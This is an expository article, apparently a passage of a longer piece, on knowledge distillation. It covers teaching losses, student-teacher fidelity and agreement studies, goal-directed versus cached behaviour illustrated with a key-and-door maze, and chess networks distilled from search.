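# Distilling large and reasoning models into small, fast students, and what transfers

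## What distillation copies, and how to tell reasoning from stored conclusions

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or slower, and developers deploy the student. Rich Caruana and collaborators showed that a single small model could acquire what a large collection of models had learned. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) later generalized the method and gave it its current name. Developers have since applied it to image classifiers, speech recognizers, translation systems, chess programs and the language models behind chatbots.

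A student can match its teacher's outputs without producing them the same way. Hinton and colleagues proposed treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the network that computes it, since otherwise it would make no sense for a small network to take over a large one's knowledge. But a teacher may reach an output by working out what each option would lead to, while the student has only stored that output. The difference shows only when the inputs become unfamiliar or the goal changes.

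Developers accept this uncertainty because small, fast models take less computation to run. Training happens once and can use a lot of computation, but a deployed system has to answer many users quickly. In speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten models and distilled the average into one model of the original size, which kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, built a translation student that ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Models that write out their reasoning use more computation because they generate more words. If a teacher writes 2,000 words of working before a 20-word answer, a student that gives only the answer writes about a hundredth as much, and its smaller size can reduce the computation further.

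### Three kinds of teaching signal

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training feeds the network an input, measures how far its output is from a target, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. People supply the targets in ordinary training, such as the label "BMW" for a photograph, while in distillation the teacher model supplies them.

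A language model is a network that takes a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before its answer.

The usual measure of the gap is cross-entropy. When the target is one particular token, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave it: 0.11 if the student gave the token 90%, 0.69 at 50%, 4.6 at 1%. Write x for the question, p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. The simplest target is the teacher's final answer, a, without any working:

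L = −log p(a | x)

This produces a direct-answer student, one that goes from the question to the conclusion without writing a trace first. To produce a trace student, the developer keeps everything the teacher wrote, t₁ to tₙ, trace and answer together, and adds up the loss over the tokens:

L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The second formula comes from Kim and Rush, who used it for translation. They wanted the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to whole sentences, but that requires a sum over every possible sentence. So they used the single sentence that the teacher's beam search produced. Beam search extends several partial sentences at once and returns the best one. This worked well, even though in German-to-English translation that sentence held, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

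A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can use those as the target. At each position j the student then tries to match the teacher's whole distribution over the vocabulary, with k running over all tokens:

L = −Σⱼ Σₖ q(k | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) · log p(k | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The text t may come from a dataset, from the teacher or, in on-policy distillation, from the student itself. Hinton and colleagues started with the simplest case, an image classifier, which has a single position and one k per category. They pointed out that a good classifier's mistakes contain information that a bare label leaves out. For example, a photograph of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still far greater than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

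Because such probabilities are often too small to affect training, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). If the scores were 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at T = 1 would be 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they would be 70%, 21% and 9%, which makes the last two large enough to affect the student's training.

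The effect can be large. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. So a student can learn things that are not in its data's labels. But it is still learning about the teacher's outputs, and a more detailed description of those outputs need not reveal the procedure that produced them.

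### Reasoning at the time of choice, and looking up the result

Psychologists who study animal learning have long faced the same ambiguity. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because the lever has come to trigger the press. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes both possibilities in terms of reinforcement learning, the theory of how to learn actions from reward.

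A model-based controller stores the immediate consequences of each action and computes, at the moment of choice, where a chain of actions would end. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of eventually getting the reward after action a in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) the chance that a leads from s to s′. Then

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

and the calculation stops at the final situations, where Q is simply the reward on offer. Since it explores a branching set of futures, it also goes by the name of tree search. A model-free controller keeps only the numbers Q(s, a), which it has adjusted little by little through experience. Daw and colleagues call this caching. Looking up a number is quick. But the number holds no record of what the reward was or why the action led to it, so when the reward loses its value the number stays where it was.

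Means-ends reasoning, the general form of the model-based method, is choosing an action by working out, at the time of choice, that it leads to the goal. A cached conclusion is a stored link from a situation to an action or answer, which the agent uses without working out again why it was right.

Experimenters use outcome devaluation to find out which of the two drives a rat. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the method in detail. The rat first learns to press a lever for pellets. Then, without any lever pressing, the experimenter gives it the pellets followed by an injection that makes it sick, so it learns to reject them. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn afresh that pressing now brings something nasty. If it presses less, it must have connected the press with the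 pellet and the pellet with its new value. If it presses as before, psychologists call the behaviour a habit. Daw and colleagues report that moderately trained rats pressed less, while rats with long training on one lever and one food kept pressing. Rats with long training on two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the change in value.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct optimization, which computes a solution to each new problem, from amortized optimization, which collects problems with their solutions and trains a network to map one to the other. The term comes from accounting by way of statistics. Building the dataset and training the network take a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. By this definition, distילling a teacher that searches or reasons is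 amortized optimization. Kim and Rush's translation student is an early example. It scored 4.2 points higher than an undistilled network on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, when both wrote word by word, and 1.7 points higher when both used beam search. The student had probably absorbed part of what the teacher's search contributed, so it had less need to search itself.

The drawback of an amortized system, according to Millidge, is that it depends on how well its network generalizes. A network trained on solutions tends to stay near them, while a planner given more time can find an action unlike anything it has done before.

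### A key and a locked door

Suppose an agent must get through a door in a grid maze, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. The key is three squares east of the start. The door is two squares east and three squares north of the start, so it is five steps from the start and four from the key. In every training maze the door is locked, so the teacher, which plans its routes, fetches the key and then goes to the door, taking 3 + 4 = 7 steps. The student learns to copy those routes.

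If the door is now unlocked, a student that reasons from means to ends walks straight to it in 5 steps, because the key no longer serves any purpose. A student with a cached policy still takes 7 steps because it picks up the key first, as if the key were worth having for its own sake.

No amount of training data of this kind can distinguish the two students. Call the reasoner's rule A ("take the shortest route that gets through the door") and the cached rule B ("go to the key, then to the door"). When the door is locked, A and B give the same moves, and therefore the same probabilities, in every maze. Each of the three losses depends only on the student's probabilities on the training inputs, so the two rules have equal losses. Which rule the student learns depends on which is easier for its network to represent, and B has the advantage that it can ignore the lock.

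Reasoning traces are of limited help because a student can learn to repeat them without doing the reasoning. If the door was locked in every training maze, the student can learn to copy the teacher's sentence "the door is locked, so the key comes first" for any maze without checking the lock. Repeating a memorized sentence fails when the trace has to differ from maze to maze, as when it counts the steps to the key.

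Adding unlocked doors to the training set distinguishes the rules, because rule B then gives a different answer from the teacher. But a student could also fit this data by storing two responses, one for locked doors and one for open ones. It would then walk 5 steps to an open door without working anything out. So a change can reveal reasoning only if the training data did not already cover it.

Researchers have built this situation in experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest took a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test the researchers reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless to it. Sometimes it spent the rest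 of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls maze levels with 3 keys and 10 chests mostly "non-distinguishing", because an agent that values keys behaves there much like one that values chests. It calls levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly "distinguishing". These agents learned from reward, not from a teacher, but the ambiguity is in the data, so a student that copies faces it too.

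The result is less clear-cut for a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave text maps of small grids to GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model has a lasting association between keys and progress in games. But a fixed policy of fetching keys would have picked up the key every time, and the model left it alone in the other 83% of runs.

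### Four tests

Unlocking the door changes the situation but not the goal. The devaluation test instead keeps the door locked and removes the reward for reaching the goal. If each step carries a small penalty, an agent that works out consequences will stay where it is, while an agent with a cached route will still walk its seven steps.

A student can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, distinguish changes in reward from changes in where actions lead, such as a newly blocked passage in a maze. They also simulate a method that lies between search and caching, the successor representation. An agent of this type stores how often it can expect to visit each later situation and multiplies those expectations by the current rewards. When a reward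 changes, it adjusts at once. When a route changes it often fails, because its expectations date from the old layout. In the example the number of steps would be:

| What the student has learned | Door locked, as in training | Door unlocked | Door locked, nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To work out the route each time | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A stored route | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stored expectations about where moves lead, combined with current rewards | 7 | 7 | 0 |

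Studies of people suggest that such results should be read with care. Attempts to turn people's deliberate actions into habits through long practice have mostly failed; *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five unsuccessful experiments. In other studies, many participants kept responding for a devalued food, even after little training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these participants still wanted the food. They repeated the procedure with 107 students, using money instead of food so that one of the two outcomes came to mean a loss. Habit-like responding became much rarer, and what remained was most common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked less well or who had misunderstood the instructions. A language model can also appear to act from habit when it has only missed information.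 If it overlooks the line of the prompt that describes the door as open, its seven steps are evidence of careless reading, and its planning may be sound. An experimenter should first check that the student can report the state of the lock.

A student may also fail a test of something it is able to do. Bouton finds that habits suppress goal-directed control without erasing it, and that moving a rat to a different setting can bring it back. One would have to test whether a different prompt does the same for a student.

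Experimenters can test a student by removing or altering its trace, which they cannot do with rats. A language model reads what it has written, so the trace can hold intermediate results for later use. Millidge regards such written-out reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization. If an experimenter changes "the door is locked" to "the door is open", a student that relies on its trace should head straight for the door. If it still goes for the key, the sentence was not guiding its action. Deleting the whole trace shows how much of the student's success depends on having written it. A student that succeeds without one may have cached the answer or worked it out internally.

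Only the last of the four tests, inspecting the internal computation, can settle that. People disagree about how much a network can work out in a single pass from input to output. Millidge expected powerful search to be hard to fit into one pass, because a pass has a fixed length and cannot loop. In the comments on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, one reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Another doubted that skilful imitation of purposeful people is evidence of search, because large-scale training might instead produce rules of thumb that together result in purposeful behaviour.

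Behaviour alone can leave such a dispute open for a long time. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes the case of animals that stop trying to escape electric shocks after a period of having no control over them. One theory was that the animals had learned that their actions were useless. Another was that passivity is the default and that animals with control learn to suppress it. For decades, the two theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Experimenters finally distinguished between them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that did have control. A day later, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had any.

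The tools for language models are newer. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B and recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, so much of the model's seemingly aimless behaviour may have been reasonable planning from a poor map. Recovering a map with a probe does not prove that the model uses it to choose moves. The causal evidence for that is weaker, since the model's moves changed only when the researchers altered the internal activity in all of its layers at once.

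Few systems will fall entirely on one side. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, treat goal-directed and habitual control as two ends of what is probably a spectrum. Daw and colleagues note that programs commonly search a few steps ahead and then use cached values for everything beyond, so a single decision uses both. A student's trace can mix them too. The student might recall from training that locked doors need keys, count the steps in this maze correctly, and end with a stock sentence declaring the route the shortest. If it still counts correctly in mazes twice the size but never checks the lock, it has learned part of the teacher's method, and a single pass-or-fail score would not show which part.

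## Image classifiers and small language models that outperform their agreement with the teacher

Counting how often a student and its teacher give the same output is easier than observing whether they reason the same way. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students often disagree with their teachers on about a fifth of test inputs, even when the student has the same architecture as the teacher and scores higher. They therefore distinguish fidelity, how closely a student matches its teacher, from generalization, how well it does on new inputs similar to its training data.

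### Two measures of fidelity

The simpler measure is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models' most probable answers coincide. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, over n inputs,

Agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxₖ q(k | xᵢ) = argmaxₖ p(k | xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. The other measure, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distributions:

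KL = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ q(k | xᵢ) · log( q(k | xᵢ) / p(k | xᵢ) )

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical, and it grows when the student gives little probability to an answer that the teacher considers likely. *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) reports a case where a teacher put the chance that a piece of code had a security flaw at 99% and its student put it at 51%. Both answered "flawed", so they agree, but the divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.51) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.49) ≈ 0.62.

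The accuracy of two models only loosely determines how often they agree. Suppose each classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they agree on all 100. If the first gets photographs 1 to 20 wrong and the second gets 21 to 40 wrong, they agree on only 60.

Accurate models also agree when neither has learned from the other, because both are often right. Stanton and colleagues imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, and the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, but that does not make the 75% model a better distillation. As a control, they distilled students in the same way from a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues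 (2024) make a similar comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A distilled student agreed with the teacher on 81.2% of images, only 4.4 points more than the same network trained on ordinary labels, which agreed on 76.8%.

### Identical networks that still disagree

Distillation can produce a near-perfect copy of the teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then used a very large set of other characters to distill it into a second network with the same architecture. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

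They then tried the same with ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student again had the same architecture, so the student could in principle copy the teacher perfectly by learning the same parameters. They added up to 50,000 computer-generated images to the training set. As they added more, agreement on the test images rose but stayed below 80%, and the student's accuracy, which had started above the teacher's, fell towards it. A student can only outscore its teacher if it fails to copy it exactly, and in this case copying more closely reduced the student's advantage.

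The result changed when the teacher was an average of three ResNet-56 networks, which is more accurate than any one of them. Synthetic images then raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy. Whether closer copying improves the student's accuracy seems to depend on how much more accurate the teacher is than the student would have been if trained without a teacher.

Lack of capacity can't be the main reason a student disagrees with a teacher of identical architecture. Doubling the depth of students that learned from averaged teachers raised agreement by only two or three points. Stanton and colleagues also found low agreement with another architecture, on ImageNet, and in classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

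The student may also have been trained on the wrong images to match the teacher. The researchers tried rotating, recolouring and blending the photographs, using the average of five networks as the teacher. The best variant reached 86% agreement, against 84.5% for simple flips and crops at the same temperature. Using photographs that the teacher had never trained on helped a little, but agreement peaked at about 85%.

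They concluded that the root cause was optimization: training does not find the parameters that would reproduce the teacher, even on the training images. With heavy distortion of the images, a student identical to its teacher matched it on only 60% of them. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The most telling experiment started this student part of the way towards the solution, at

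θ = λ·θ_teacher + (1 − λ)·θ_random

where θ stands for all the parameters. With λ at 0.25 or less, training settled on a poor match. At 0.375 agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a good solution existed, but training from an ordinary starting point missed it.

Optimization probably doesn't explain everything, though. With 50,000 synthetic images, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher on 95% of the training data but on less than 80% of the test images. Most of that disagreement appeared only on new images, where the training data did not determine the student's answer.

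### Whether closer copying helps

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared students with their teachers on individual inputs and found that students systematically exaggerated the teacher's level of confidence in most of more than 20 image and language settings. When a teacher image classifier gave its top answer a low probability, the student typically gave that answer an even lower one. Many language students gave even higher probabilities to answers the teacher was already confident about.

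Their explanation is that training picks up strong patterns in the data before weak ones, and distillation does this twice. In linear regression, the case for which they prove it, a model trained for time t has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern of strength λ (here a property of the data, not the mixing weight above). A student of a teacher that stopped at time T has learned

(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

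Suppose a teacher and its student each train for 3 units of time on a strong pattern with λ = 1 and a weak one with λ = 0.1. The teacher learns 95% of the strong pattern and 26% of the weak one, while the student learns 90% and 7%. When the teacher had learned 90% of the strong pattern, it had already learned 21% of the weak one, so the student relies more heavily on the strong pattern than the teacher did. If the weak pattern is mostly noise, the student's imperfect copying will make it more accurate than the teacher.

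In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data and reached a more favourable view of fidelity. They distilled each student on a fraction of the teacher's images and trained an identical student on the correct labels for the same images. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the distilled student reached 61% accuracy and the student trained on labels 35%. With the full dataset, the advantage shrank to 2 points. On small datasets, the students whose agreement with the teacher rose most also gained most in accuracy, though agreement never reached 100%. Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as a revision of the 2021 conclusions.

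The two findings are compatible. A student with little data can learn a lot from its teacher, while a network identical to the teacher and trained on all the data has almost nothing to learn from it and may benefit from small deviations. But the correlation does not prove that copying caused the gain, because a student that improves from 35% to 61% will agree more often with any good classifier. The control with a different teacher was meant to detect this confounding.

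Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models from two openly available families, Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3, into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested the students on 19 tasks in mathematics, commonsense questions and instruction following. Small students benefited most. On mathematics, distillation improved the smallest Qwen model by 10.4% over ordinary fine-tuning and the 7-billion-parameter one by 0.2%.

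Small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 89.1% of answers in AddSub and 94.5% in MultiArith, two sets of simple arithmetic word problems. Agreement this high can result from high accuracy alone, since two models that each solve 97% of the problems must agree on at least 94%. Students that agreed more with the teacher did not tend to perform better, with a rank correlation between agreement and performance of −0.63 on MultiArith and close to zero on AddSub. This comparison pools students of different sizes, which gain very different amounts from distillation, so it doesn't show what would happen if a given student copied the teacher more closely.

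Ramesh and colleagues also used BLEU, a measure of translation quality, to compare the students' written working with the teacher's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between BLEU score and performance was 0.01. BLEU counts shared runs of words, so a student that did the same calculation in different words would score lower, but a measure based on similarity of meaning ranked the students in almost the same order as BLEU did.

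They then added random noise to the teacher's raw scores before distilling. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 did little damage, so the students did not need the exact scores. One 1.5-billion-parameter student, for example, lost 3.6% on mathematics. But the students did need the information in the scores: when the standard deviation was 5, the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter student fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

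*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found a similar pattern in SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student coding agent that learned to repair software from recorded attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all of the teacher's types of action. The paper also compared their tool signatures, a measure of how an agent uses its tools, and found that the student shared only 20.4% of the teacher's when it succeeded and 19.3% when it failed. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could raise success rates, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak support for that.

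Researchers disagree about whether fidelity improves accuracy, and it seems to depend on the amount of data, the teacher's lead over the student and the type of model. High fidelity also doesn't by itself show that a student has learned to reason. In the earlier example of the maze with the locked door, a student that plans its route but miscounts in one maze out of five will agree with the teacher in about 80% of the training mazes, while a student that has stored "key, then door" will agree in all of them. The second student has higher fidelity and a better score, but it has not learned to plan. Telling the two apart requires measuring their agreement with the teacher in mazes where the door is open.

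### Agreement when the inputs change

Few researchers have made that kind of measurement. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than thirty distillation methods in which students' performance fell substantially under distribution shift. But that drop does not show whether their teachers would have failed on the same inputs.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues provide the clearest direct evidence, using a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds-100. Every training image shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water, so a network can classify it correctly from either the bird or the background. The teacher had extra training to make it use the bird. Its accuracy was 99.0% on the familiar combinations and 61.2% on reversed ones, such as a land bird on water.

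Four students with different architectures scored between 20.5% and 27.5% on the reversed images. They agreed with the teacher on 55.5% to 59.0% of them, where chance would give 50%. Even these agreement rates overstate what the students had learned. For the student with the lowest accuracy and agreement, the figures imply that both models were right on about 19% of the images and both wrong on about 37%, so two thirds of their agreement was shared mistakes. The teacher was right and the student wrong on another 43%, apparently mostly because the student had learned to classify the background.

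The teacher's probabilities on the training images were consistent with classifying by either the bird or the background, and the students learned to use the background, which the teacher had been trained to avoid. When the students also had to match a heat map of the image regions behind each of the teacher's answers, their agreement with the teacher on the reversed images rose to between 64.4% and 68.7%, but their accuracy was still below 38%.

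Renaming a program's variables alters the code without changing what it does. Awal and colleagues tested compressed versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models that classify code. On unaltered code, these students came within three percentage points of their teachers' accuracy at predicting security flaws, but disagreed with them on 29% to 36% of the functions. Some of this disagreement may be random, because the teachers themselves were right only about 61% of the time. When the task was to recognize whether two snippets do the same thing, the teachers scored over 96% and the students disagreed with them 3% to 7% of the time.

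The students were usually less robust to renaming than the teacher, a weakness not visible in those small figures. On the snippet task, one method of searching for misleading names overturned 16.9% of the CodeBERT teacher's correct answers and 48.6% of one student's. Most other comparisons also favoured the teacher, often by less, and in a few the student was more robust. *Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks* (2025) also found compressed code models four times less robust than the originals. But Awal and colleagues searched for misleading names separately for each model, so their figures compare robustness, not agreement on the same altered code. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposes a measure closer to that kind of agreement, which starts from an input on which teacher and student agree and looks for a small change that makes them disagree.

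A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a student has copied its teacher's procedure. The student bird classifiers learned a different rule from their teacher's, even though the teacher used the right feature and the students had matching probabilities to learn from.

### Reporting what a student loses

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that researchers routinely draw the stronger conclusion anyway. Wang calls it the retention assumption. If m is the main score, T the teacher, S the student and c some other capability, the assumption is that

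m(S) ≈ m(T) implies c(S) ≈ c(T)

Nothing guarantees this, because training and evaluation constrain only the outputs they measure. Wang proposes measuring the loss of each capability that matters for the intended use:

Δ_c = average over x in D_c of d_c( φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x) )

Here D_c is a set of inputs on which the capability matters, φ_c is something observable about each model, and d_c is the difference between the two models' values of φ_c. In the bird experiment, D_c would be the reversed images, φ_c would be the predicted class, and d_c would be 1 when the classes differ. The loss for the worst student would be 44.5%, which the score on familiar images does not reflect.

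Authors would publish the results in a short "Distillation Loss Statement". It would list the student's intended use, its main score, the other capabilities that matter and how they were tested. It would also say which losses the authors found, which they accept and which they did not measure. For reasoning students, Wang suggests testing whether they check their own work, how they handle problems near the limit of their ability, and whether their traces reflect how they reached the answer.

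Wang supports the proposal with a checklist of 50 distillation papers, offered as an illustration rather than a systematic review, and with separate studies of robustness, privacy, calibration and other properties. This evidence establishes that losses occur, but not how common or large they are in a typical student.

One objection is that distillation was always meant to discard something. Wang replies that developers should then say what they discarded. Another objection is that the extra tests cost money, and Wang accepts that a narrow, low-risk application may need only a brief statement. Developers who can see only the teacher's outputs can still compare repeated answers, refusals and tool use.

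A harder objection is that some differences are improvements. The CIFAR-100 student that beat its teacher differed from it in useful ways, and nobody would want the bird students to copy the teacher's errors on the reversed images. Wang responds by classifying each difference as harmful, acceptable or intended, without fixed thresholds. This leaves much of the judgment to the developer, who also chooses the test inputs. The statement has a place for unmeasured losses, but developers can list only the ones they think of, and a student that stores conclusions may fail in a situation its developer never thought to test.

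## Chess search distilled into a network that does not search

In the maze example, the teacher plans its routes, and the student may have learned only to repeat them. Chess offers a real version of this case. The strongest chess programs choose a move by searching through sequences of moves and replies and comparing the resulting positions. Researchers have trained neural networks on the results of such searches, then had the networks play without searching. Because a chess program can grade a move in almost any position, researchers can also test these students on positions that were not in the training data, and even on games with a different objective.

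### Turning a search into training targets

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, started from 10 million games played on Lichess, a free chess website. They had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, rate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds of search for each move. Stockfish gives its ratings in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted into winning chances:

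win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · centipawns))

Under this formula, a one-pawn advantage gives a 59% chance of winning, and a nine-pawn advantage, about the value of a queen, gives 96%. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers set the chance of winning to 100%, however many moves the mate would take. This large-scale amortization produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken a single processor 24 years.

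The student was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. It receives a position s and a move a, and spreads its probability over 128 equal ranges of winning chance. The loss is again a cross-entropy:

L = −Σ_z q(z) · log P(z | s, a)

Here z runs over the 128 ranges and P is the student's probability. The target q puts most of its weight on the range that contains Stockfish's rating and a little on the neighbouring ones, so a near miss costs less than a wild guess. To choose a move, the student rates every legal one and plays the move with the highest average:

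move(s) = argmaxₐ Σ_z z · P(z | s, a)

If the network splits its probability evenly between a 60% and a 70% chance of winning after a knight move, the average is 65%, and the knight move ranks above a queen move rated at 62%. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each decision takes about 30 passes through the network, none of which plays out the opponent's reply.

The ratings also cover the bad moves. A small student with 9 million parameters that learned from ratings of all the moves solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, while one of the same size that learned only the best move solved 65.7%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position supplies about 30 ratings but only one best move.

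Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program usually called Leela, distills its own search. It combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the lines of play that look most promising. One output of the network, the policy, gives a probability for every move and so suggests where to search. Another, the value, predicts who will win. After each search the program counts how often it visited each move, N(s, a), and the policy learns to match the shares:

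target(a | s) = N(s, a) / Σ_b N(s, b)

If a search divides 600 visits among three moves as 420, 150 and 30, the policy's training target is 70%, 25% and 5%. The policy learns to predict in a single pass the result of a search that used hundreds of passes. When researchers switch off the search and let the policy choose the moves, they test the student (the policy) without its teacher (the search).

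### How much of the teacher's strength the student keeps

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points in their games, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament and also set each player 10,000 puzzles from Lichess, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was right:

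| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 search steps | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The student finished 412 rating points behind its teacher, so it should score about 9% against the teacher. Search also added at least 440 points to Leela's rating. These students have kept much, but not all, of what search contributes.

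The student's best-known result is a rating of 2895 against people in blitz games (a few minutes per player) on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs, it reached only 2299. They suggest the gap arises because people resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. Online ratings are well above those from over-the-board games, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls required for the grandmaster title.

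On Lichess, the student also had help from Stockfish, which chose among the student's five best moves when the student rated them all above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The researchers added this rule because the student sometimes failed to finish off a won game. A checkmate in three moves and one in five both count as 100%, and the rating doesn't include the moves that lead to mate, as the result of a search would. The student also has no memory of its previous move, so it can switch from one winning plan to another. In one game, a smaller student passed over a mate in three and began a mate in five, with no guarantee that it would continue the same way on its next turn.

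However, the student cannot have looked up the puzzle answers. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so even if it solved all of those, the puzzles it solved from new positions make up at least 94% of the set. (In the ordinary test games the overlap was 14.7%, mostly in the openings.) It would also have had trouble storing its training ratings one by one, since there were 57 for every parameter. This rules out only a table of positions. The student could still use a large collection of rules of thumb, such as rating a knight highly when it attacks the king and queen together, which would apply to new positions too even though each rule is a cached conclusion.

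Newer students are stronger and need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) distilled Leela's search into a 191-million-parameter network designed around the geometry of the board. Its policy chooses a move in one pass, using less than a fiftieth of the computation that the student of Ruoss and colleagues needs. It reached 2374 Elo, compared with 2299 for that student. When the network instead rated the position after each legal move, it reached 2466.

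A network can improve at puzzles and still become weaker at playing chess. When Miłosz and colleagues trained this type of network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

### New positions and a new goal

A student that has learned to work out moves from the rules should cope with boards unlike those it trained on. To test this, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own 270-million-parameter student using only Stockfish's best move in each of 525 million positions. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can occur in real games, because a pawn that crosses the board turns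 into another piece, but they made up less than half a percent of the data.

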